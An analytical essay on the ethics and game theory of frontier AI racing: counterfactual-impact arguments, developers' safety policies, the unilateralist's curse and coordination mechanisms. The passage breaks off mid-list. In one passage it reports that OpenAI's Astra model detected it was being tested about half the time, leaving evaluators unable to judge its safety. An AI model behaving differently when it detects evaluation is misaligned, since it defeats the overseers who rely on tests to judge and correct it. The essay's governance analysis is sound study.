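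In practice, the connection between companies' decisions may be too weak to matter much. Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty people he knew, many of them academics, inviting them to play a game in which each would do well if everyone cooperated but could always earn more by being selfish. Fourteen chose to be selfish and six cooperated. The selfish players earned $43 each and the cooperators $15, though everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. AI companies probably differ from one another more than Hofstadter's friends did. The most careful companies might also be the most alike, in which case one company's decision to stop would mainly be evidence that the other careful companies were stopping.

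This argument gives no reason to stop if the others are certain to carry on. It mainly shows that people may be too quick to assume their rivals' choices are fixed when those rivals assume the same about them.

### Counting only the difference

Consequentialists judge an action only by comparing the world in which a person takes it with the world in which they don't. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability*, an online post about careers, calls this the "God view" because only a god could calculate the difference exactly.

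Judging people by what would have happened without them doesn't always excuse them. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) gives the example of two people who save two lives together when neither could have saved anyone alone. Each should count both lives, because both would have been lost if either rescuer hadn't helped. By the same logic, if a catastrophe needed the work of two companies, each would be responsible for all of it. A company escapes responsibility only if the harm would have happened without it, which isn't the case if its rivals rely on its discoveries.

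William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, applies the idea to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He begins with Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity or take a lucrative job and give away two-thirds of her salary. Many people want the charity job. If Sophie would save ten lives a week in it and the next candidate would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking it. If she becomes a banker and donates, nearly all the good her donations do is extra, because the bank would otherwise have hired someone who gave away very little.

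MacAskill then argues that this can hold even for what he calls morally controversial jobs, including some in oil, finance and the arms industry. He knows that many people think it is wrong to harm some people in order to help others. Nobody may kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five more. But he thinks a replaceable worker is usually in a different position:

| Job | Compared with the person who would otherwise do it | MacAskill's comparison | His verdict |
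|---|---|---|---|
| Oil engineer who donates | Emits no more carbon, so nobody is worse off | Jim shooting one captive who would have died anyway | Better than an innocent job that pays much less |
| Trader who avoids the most damaging trades | Does less harm, but to different people | Diverting a runaway train from five people towards one | Can be better even without donations |
| Trader who does as much harm or more | Makes some people worse off as a side effect | Bombing a munitions factory to end a war early | Acceptable only if the donations do far more good |

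Sophie makes nobody worse off by becoming an oil engineer, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill says that if we asked the world's poorest people what she should do, all who understood the situation would tell her to take the job.

MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but he thinks few graduates are like George. Many have no deep convictions about oil or finance. Others dislike such jobs because the people who do them usually cause harm. He thinks this dislike is a mistake if taking the job would reduce the harm. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but did so to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than leaving would have. His other example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.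 Anyone who believes it is always wrong to work for an evil organisation has to explain why Schindler was right to do this.

Schindler and Engels are good examples against an absolute rule, but they had much better reasons than "someone else would have done it". They used their positions to achieve something their replacements would not have attempted. MacAskill's argument offers little support to someone who takes a harmful job and keeps the salary.

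It is also unclear how far MacAskill's argument extends. He excludes reprehensible jobs such as contract killing, partly because few decent people could do them and partly because there are stronger moral reasons against them. But if the victim would die anyway and the killer gives the fee to charity, nobody is worse off and some people are better off, just as in the oil case. MacAskill is surely right to exclude contract killing, but to do so he has to rely on the idea that some acts are wrong even when they make no difference, which consequentialists deny.

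A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre also warns that bankers who donate can feel wholly responsible for the good their money does, but they share responsibility for the harm with thousands of colleagues, so the harm feels lighter than it should. The post quotes a man with more than three decades on Wall Street who thought the mortgage securitisation industry could not have repaired the damage it did even by giving away all the money it ever made.

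The differences that individuals make don't always add up to the effect of the group. Suppose a hundred replaceable traders together do 200 units of harm, and each donates enough to do one unit of good. Each can correctly say that their choice made the world one unit better, but together they have done twice as much harm as good. MacAskill admits that his advice assumes most people won't follow it. It is meant for an individual in an industry that will carry on unchanged, so it can't show that the industry should exist.

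Replaceability is also difficult to establish. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) points out that one replacement can lead to others. If an engineer turns down an AI company, the company may hire someone from a university, whose job then goes to someone else, and so on. Each step has its own effects, so comparing one worker with the next candidate can be misleading. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Todd and MacAskill founded, later became more cautious about the idea. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises that people who are a good fit for a job probably aren't especially replaceable. Anyone claiming that their work has little impact needs a detailed study of that profession.

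### The arms seller's defence

Arms companies and governments have long used the no-difference argument to defend selling weapons to brutal regimes. Glover's example was British weapons sales to South Africa under apartheid. The argument was that if Britain refused to sell, another country would, so the only effect of refusing would be the loss of British jobs.

The defence works only if the buyer could get equally good weapons from another seller at the same time and price. If refusing makes the weapons more expensive, or delays them by a year, it has made a difference. The defence also assumes that other sellers' willingness to supply the weapons is fixed, but an agreement can change it. When the UN Security Council made an arms embargo against South Africa compulsory in November 1977, many of the countries that might have replaced one another as suppliers were now bound by a promise not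 to sell.

Even if the defence succeeds, the company still made the sale mainly for money. Many people would think less of a company that knowingly profited from a massacre, even if a competitor would otherwise have taken the profit.

An AI developer can say that comparing it to an arms seller is unfair, because most of its customers are not trying to hurt anyone and its products do a great deal of good. That difference is important, but an arms seller can say that the soldiers who fire the weapons bear most of the responsibility for the deaths. An AI developer may not have that excuse. If its system causes a catastrophe that none of the users intended, the developer is the most obvious party to hold responsible.

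### A risk that nobody agreed to

In online debates about whether a safety-minded company should build frontier AI, critics sometimes say that it would still be wrong to murder Bob if two other people were planning to. Defenders reply that building AI is nothing like murder, because it might not hurt anyone, it could do enormous good, and everyone is already in danger from the other developers.

AI developers are taking a risk, which is much easier to justify than murder if the risk is small. But when the harm is uncertain, it is also harder to claim that one company's work makes no difference. Suppose that three companies each build a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%. With two companies it is 19%, so each company adds about eight percentage points. One company's system adds nothing only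 if all the systems would fail under the same conditions, or if the first system to arrive determines the outcome. A developer that compares itself with the second gunman needs evidence that one of these is true.

The expected benefits do less to justify taking part if rivals would build the same system on the same day, because those rivals would also provide the same cures and economic growth. A developer can't discount the harm because it would happen anyway and still take credit for benefits that would also happen anyway. Subtracting both leaves mostly the developer's profits and whatever it would do differently from its rivals. Those differences may be very important, but a developer that relies on them is claiming to be better than its rivals, which is a different argument from saying they would simply replace it.

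The consent objection is the hardest to answer. Nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe, not even people who refuse to use AI, companies that decline to build it or employees who resign in protest. A defender can reply that these people would be in at least as much danger if the developer stayed out. That is a good answer if imposing a risk is wrong only because of the extra danger. But a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient, who was entitled to decide, even if another surgeon would otherwise have done the same operation.

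Nobody can ask for consent to every risk they impose on others. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without asking them. But governments license drivers, enforce speed limits and require insurance, and most pedestrians benefit from roads. A developer could reasonably make a similar defense if public authorities had set an acceptable level of risk and checked that the company stayed below it. Without such rules, a few companies are deciding how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. Insurance also couldn't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

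Some critics think there should be a simple rule against building anything that might kill everyone, whatever other people do. Smart would probably have called this rule worship, but his objection applies to people who *know* that breaking the rule would do more good, and developers are guessing. They also stand to make a great deal of money if they guess in favour of going ahead. They therefore have a good consequentialist reason to distrust their own calculations and give a simple rule more weight, though an absolute rule would be hard to defend if following it clearly made a catastrophe more likely.

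### What remains for a company and for an employee

A company that makes no difference to the outcome doesn't make the world more dangerous by going ahead, and it can't fairly be accused of causing a catastrophe that rivals would have caused at the same time and in the same way. But it also adds no benefits, so it loses its best reason for going ahead. It can still wrong people by risking their lives without their permission, and it is accountable for what its own systems do.

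A company that defends carrying on by saying it would stop if its rivals did should also be willing to say so publicly and support rules that would bind them all. If it blames its rivals for the race while lobbying against such rules, it is helping to create the situation it uses as an excuse. Parfit's later view supports this conclusion. Even if each company is right to carry on when the others do, they may be acting wrongly together, and each has a reason to help change that where it can.

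Whether it is wrong for an employee to take part depends more on the particular job. Williams's argument applies to people who already believe the work is wrong, and Kutz's to people who know they are helping with something reckless. Neither argument gives an employee who builds a secure data centre or tests models for dangerous behaviour much reason to resign, even if the company as a whole shouldn't exist. MacAskill's argument could even favour staying, if the employee does something valuable that a replacement wouldn't.

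Employees should also be careful not to treat a small effect as zero. If leaving reduced the risk of human extinction by one in a million, it would save, in expectation, about 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Staying could reduce the risk by just as much. With so many lives at stake, a tiny probability is not a good reason to ignore the question.

Glover was most willing to accept the no-difference excuse from a scientist with a family to feed, no influence and no other prospects. This describes very few senior AI researchers, who can usually find other well-paid work and whose colleagues would notice if they left. Explaining their reasons for leaving matters too. When Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, he stopped doing work he no longer believed in, but he hid his reasons at the time, so his colleagues had little chance to learn from his example.

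## Is it better for a careful developer to go ahead than to leave the field to others?

Developers seldom claim that they make no difference, and more often rely on the careful-developer argument. Adding a rival to the earlier launch example shows when that argument holds.

### When a rival might launch first

In that example, launching a product with a 10% chance of harm was worth 10, counting the effects on everyone. Waiting one period for research that always reveals harm was worth 85.5. Now suppose that a rival launches a similar product during the wait with probability q, and that nobody can undo the launch. If the rival's product is equally risky, its launch is also worth 10, so waiting is worth

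(1 − q) × 85.5 + q × 10 = 85.5 − 75.5q

The more likely the rival is to launch, the less the company achieves by waiting. But even if the rival is certain to launch, waiting is worth 10, the same as going first. So waiting is never worse for the world, though it may be much worse for the company's shareholders.

If the rival's product has a 15% chance of harm, its launch is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 800 = −35. Waiting is then worth 85.5 − 120.5q, and going first is better once q exceeds about 63%. The case for going first therefore requires both that others would build the technology and that they would be likely to do it worse.

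| Rival's chance of harm | Value of the rival's launch | Going first is better if the rival's chance of launching exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Never better |
| 12% | −8 | 81% |
| 15% | −35 | 63% |
| 20% | −80 | 46% |
| 30% | −170 | 30% |

Going first is also easier to justify when research would catch fewer harmful cases. If it would catch only half of them, the threshold for a 15% rival falls from 63% to 45%.

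These figures hold only if the careful company's entry doesn't make anyone hurry. Suppose the race leaves less time for testing, which raises the company's chance of causing harm from 10% to 12%. Going first is then worth −8, and the threshold against the 15% rival rises from 63% to 78%. Each further percentage point in the chance of harm adds about 7.5 points to the threshold. At 15% the company is as dangerous as the rival it meant to replace, so its argument for going first fails.

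The figures also depend on the rival staying out if the careful developer goes first. If the rival launches anyway and the two products fail independently, the chance that at least one is harmful is 23.5%. If we count the gain or loss only once, the two launches together are worth −111.5, far worse than the rival's launch alone. Even if the rival would otherwise certainly launch, going first is better only if it stops the rival at least 63% of the time (the match with the earlier 63% is a coincidence).

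AI companies have mostly failed to keep each other out of the field. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. None of the newcomers replaced the existing companies, and all four now train frontier models.

### The race to the top

Amodei's defence of Anthropic doesn't require it to keep other developers out of the field. In his November 2026 essay, he says the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks Anthropic can influence how its rivals build it. He calls this the "race to the top", and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

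He expects good practice to spread because other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and because they compete with it for recruits and sometimes for customers who care about safety. Published risk analyses should also help the public oversee the industry. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

In the launch example, Amodei is claiming that his company can reduce the rival's 15% chance of harm. Suppose one rival will launch regardless, and the careful company also launches, with an independent 10% chance of harm. To leave the world better off, the careful company has to cut the rival's chance of harm to below about 5.6%. If there are three such rivals, it only has to cut each one's chance to below about 12%, because it makes three launches safer while adding the risk of only one. The requirement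 is also easier to meet if all the products would fail for the same reasons, since the careful company then adds little risk. Amodei's argument is therefore more plausible for a crowded industry, provided his company really does influence its rivals.

There is some evidence that going ahead is better. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies built filters similar to Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and think the frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. More recently, according to Outlook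 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

It's difficult to say how much of this was due to Anthropic. Governments were also pushing for it, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. No one has measured how much the frameworks reduced the chance of a catastrophe, which is what matters in the calculation.

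Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. That part of its plan didn't work, because Anthropic couldn't produce the evidence it needed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

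Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on standards, and is encouraging others to join both races. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify the extra speed. He also complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, rivals could copy all of Anthropic's practices and still cause a disaster.

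Mowshowitz likes the effect on hiring, though he worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which could mislead the companies they turn down. His more serious point is that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less powerfully. A company just behind the leader would still pressure the leader, but would be much less likely to bring new capabilities forward itself. Anthropic would therefore have to show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed, and Amodei doesn't estimate either.

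### Joining a company that might cause a catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith gives a more worried defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he investigated risks from AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself might cause this or contribute significantly to it. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify it. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do so anyway. So he accepts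 almost all of the sequencing argument and relies on the counterfactual objection to justify building.

His case for Anthropic is that frontier companies can do valuable things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most capable models and sharing what they learn, demonstrating dangerous behaviour, setting good standards for testing and giving credible support to regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that they probably outweigh its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he says a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be strengthening a government agency or a nonprofit, and others working for a rival.

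Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to work at Anthropic depends on whether the company does more good than harm. An employee usually helps a company do more of what it is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But some jobs reduce that harm, and he thinks safety researchers can be right to work at companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic.

He also takes the objections seriously. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI safety, and he would add to that concentration. His colleagues and his shares in the company might distort his judgment, and his presence might lead outsiders to trust Anthropic too much. He and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for what he publishes about his work there, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could leave.

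He isn't persuaded by the argument that Anthropic should stop because similar people decide alike. Some developers say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so he thinks Anthropic's decision is not evidence about theirs. This reply doesn't apply to any developers whose decisions do resemble Anthropic's.

He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader asked what conditions would make this the right choice, and another wondered whether investors would replace Amodei. A third understood that a trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. The option to leave is weak protection if it depends on shareholders tolerating it, especially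 if nobody has said when the company should use it.

Another reader thought the post fully justified *not* working at Anthropic, and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working for an international treaty. This is partly unfair, since Carlsmith supports global restraint and says he hopes to help bring it about. But comparing Anthropic's existence with its absence leaves out other uses of the same talent and money. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes the related argument that slowing AI looks extremely hard, but isn't obviously harder than designing an acceptably safe version of a potentially world-conquering machine before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

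### Do careful developers stay careful?

The argument that a careful developer should go ahead assumes that the developer will stay careful under competition. Anthropic's original policy came close to making the sequencing argument a company rule. Under that policy, the company would pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The February policy still includes some promises about "highly capable" models, roughly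 those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
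| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the kind of race that people worry about most, and it may be common because the leads between US companies are so short. The policy is consistent with the launch example, where going first can be right if a more dangerous rival is likely to launch. But Anthropic itself judges how dangerous and how close its rivals are, and how careful it has been, and a mistake on any of these could lead it to go ahead when it shouldn't.

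The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed this whenever a rival was about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has since moved from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless to looser ones that it promises to tighten if rivals are careful or far behind.

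Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep, partly because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But a pause would have been a convincing sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and reporting that the risk is too high while defending a release would be less convincing. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

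Anthropic had also narrowed its commitments before. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by a few employees would hardly change the risks from models at that level. Carlsmith thinks such choices may have been reasonable but show the limits of policies a company can rewrite. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026.

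OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025. As Rodriguez (2026) explains in a podcast for 80,000 Hours, the company said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even with those conditions, one careless release could lead several careful companies to take fewer precautions than they had planned.

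Companies sometimes give up time or money for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint may have postponed the rush to build chatbots by some months, but it also left OpenAI to start it. Anthropic later held back Mythos and delayed a training run by at least six weeks, as described above. Lotz reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

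OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and test the model. But about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI released it anyway. In the launch example, waiting is valuable because the company acts on what it learns, so a company that launches after an inconclusive result gains much less from waiting.

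These cases are good evidence that some developers will delay for weeks or months, and even give up some revenue. But none of the delays required a developer to give up its place among the leaders, so they are poor evidence that any would. Carlsmith is himself wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would be commercially crippling.

### The developer who sees the least danger

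Even if every developer cared only about the common good, they could go ahead too often. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value.

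In their model, N people each estimate the value of a project and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error, and the errors are independent. If the true value is negative, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project is harmful, with a value of −1. Each person judges it correctly 84% of the time, so the formula becomes 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

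| People who could act | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Average overestimate by the most optimistic person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.54 |

Nobody in this example is biased. Their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, defer to the group or demand a larger expected benefit. In one version, projects are equally likely to be good or bad, and their values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. Two people should then each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. A person can reach a similar result by asking, "If I turned out to be the most optimistic of us all, would I still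 think this was a good idea?"

A careful developer would reject the model's assumption that the project's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it. But the curse can also affect people's estimates of their own carefulness. Suppose ten groups each consider founding an AI company to make the field safer, but any of them would actually make it more dangerous, with a value of −1. Under the model, there is an 82% chance that at least one group founds a company, sincerely believing that it will help. The founders' sincerity is weaker evidence that they will help than it seems, because the groups that doubted themselves never founded a company.

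AI developers also differ from the people in the model because they share much of the same research and often the same former colleagues. Their errors are therefore not fully independent, which weakens the curse. They also make money by going ahead, which probably pushes all their estimates in the same direction, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among disinterested people.

The principle of conformity has drawbacks too. Joseph Rotblat kept quiet in 1939 after realising that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, then told colleagues when war made a German bomb seem likely. Bostrom and colleagues describe his disclosure as a unilateral act that triggered Britain's bomb project, but think it may be too soon to say whether it was a mistake. They also concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*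 uses this concession to defend people who act without society's consent. That defence is reasonable for a new idea that people can abandon if it turns out badly, but much less reassuring when the mistake could be permanent.

The curse can also work in the other direction, when a plan needs everyone's agreement and one doubter can block it. A useful precaution for a developer deciding whether to go ahead is to get estimates from people who would gain nothing from the launch, and to agree beforehand on what finding would make it wait.

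## How could developers be brought to wait together?

Suppose two companies would each delay a dangerous model if the other did too. Each suspects that the other will carry on, so each keeps its researchers working at full speed. Each then sees the other racing ahead and concludes that its suspicion was right. Both companies acted on the belief that the other would build the model anyway, and in doing so each made the other's belief true.

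A company is unlikely to discover that a rival is racing only because it is afraid of losing, since from outside that rival looks the same as one that wants to win. Rodriguez points out that for every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies think a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first. OpenAI has complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

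### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety developers would give up in such a race. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

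Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster, ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, se/μ, equals the cost, 1/n. This gives

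s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ/(en) is at least 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is the highest level at which the second team gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it.

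With μ = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams give up safety to get ahead of each other, but in every case they finish in the same order as if they had all taken full precautions, with the most capable team first.

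Hostility between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce it slightly when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 4 and e (hostility) at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams skip precautions and a weak team seldom beats four others. A low μ has the opposite effect. As μ approaches zero, skipping precautions decides the race, and every team abandons them.

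More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. This seems to count against AI companies being more open about their progress, but the result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities when there is no agreement. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are keeping their word, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement requires. They also suggest reducing hostility by sharing technology, merging teams or working on joint projects.

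The percentages are not forecasts, and the model is simplified. Its teams all know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are, and they can only become safer by slowing down, whereas real safety research can also make a product better. The model explains why well-informed, rational developers might cut corners, but not whether they would wait if they could, because its teams can't choose to stop.

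### Would each company really wait if the others did?

How developers could be brought to wait together depends on what each company prefers, as two simple games show. In both, companies A and B each choose whether to wait or race. The numbers represent how much each company values the outcome, with A's first.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | B waits | B races |
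|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an **assurance game**, each prefers to wait if the other waits:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both games, everyone can end up racing even though the companies would be better off if everyone waited. But in the assurance game, waiting is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait. If each company puts the chance at 40%, both race. If their estimates rise to 60%, both wait, even though the technology and their preferences are the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would wait.

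Whether a company faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose a company expects to be worth 100 if everyone waits and 120 if it races alone and avoids catastrophe, but racing adds a probability r of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. It prefers to race alone when (1 − r) × 120 > 100, which means r is below about 17%. A company that puts the added risk at 5% therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 25% faces an assurance game. If these two companies are rivals, the more worried one will expect the other to race and will probably race too. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore make an agreement possible where appeals to trust would fail.

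The race among AI companies doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since both predict racing when trust is low. Better evidence would be how a company behaves once it has good reason to think its rivals have stopped, whether it lets outsiders check its work, and whether it supports laws that would bind it as well as its rivals. Carlsmith reports that some developers say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, at least for those developers. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards fits an assurance game better, but a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could make the same complaint.

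The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 were only a weak test of whether other developers would wait too. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker. But both pauses were temporary and both companies kept selling their existing models, so Google never faced rivals that had clearly stopped.

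### What promises, inspections and penalties can change

Conditional restraint is a promise to hold back if others do too. It suits the assurance game because a company risks little by making the promise and wants to keep it if the others keep theirs. Such promises are harder to rely on when more companies are involved. If each of three rivals is 90% likely to comply, the chance that all of them will is 73%. With ten rivals it is 35%, which would be too low to justify waiting if one defector could spoil the outcome for everyone else. Inspections help by making each rival's compliance more certain.

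In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to wait isn't enough, because each company gains 1 more by racing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. A law with a penalty above 1 would make waiting the better choice if inspectors caught every violator. The penalty would have to exceed 2 if they caught only half, and 5 if they caught a fifth. Fines may not deter a company that expects a successful AI system to make it the richest in history. A regulator would then need the authority to stop a training run or cut off its computing power.

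Companies that face this choice repeatedly can also punish each other for racing. Suppose that both wait until one of them races, after which both race forever. Compared with waiting, a company that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If the other company takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the chance has to be at least about 58%, so slow inspections make an agreement harder to sustain.

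This threat works only if the victim can still catch up, and Rodriguez explains how automated AI research could prevent that. If one company pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. But if a rival's AI could do all of AI research, thousands of copies working around the clock might do several months' work in that month, and improve as they went. So an agreement is probably easier to enforce before AI research is automated.

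### From an employees' statement to a bill's outline

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible, without yet asking for one, because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier.

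The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Players in an assurance game lack this knowledge. But most signatories don't control their companies, and supporting research into a brake is much easier than agreeing when to use it.

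Amodei followed in September with his three-step plan:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
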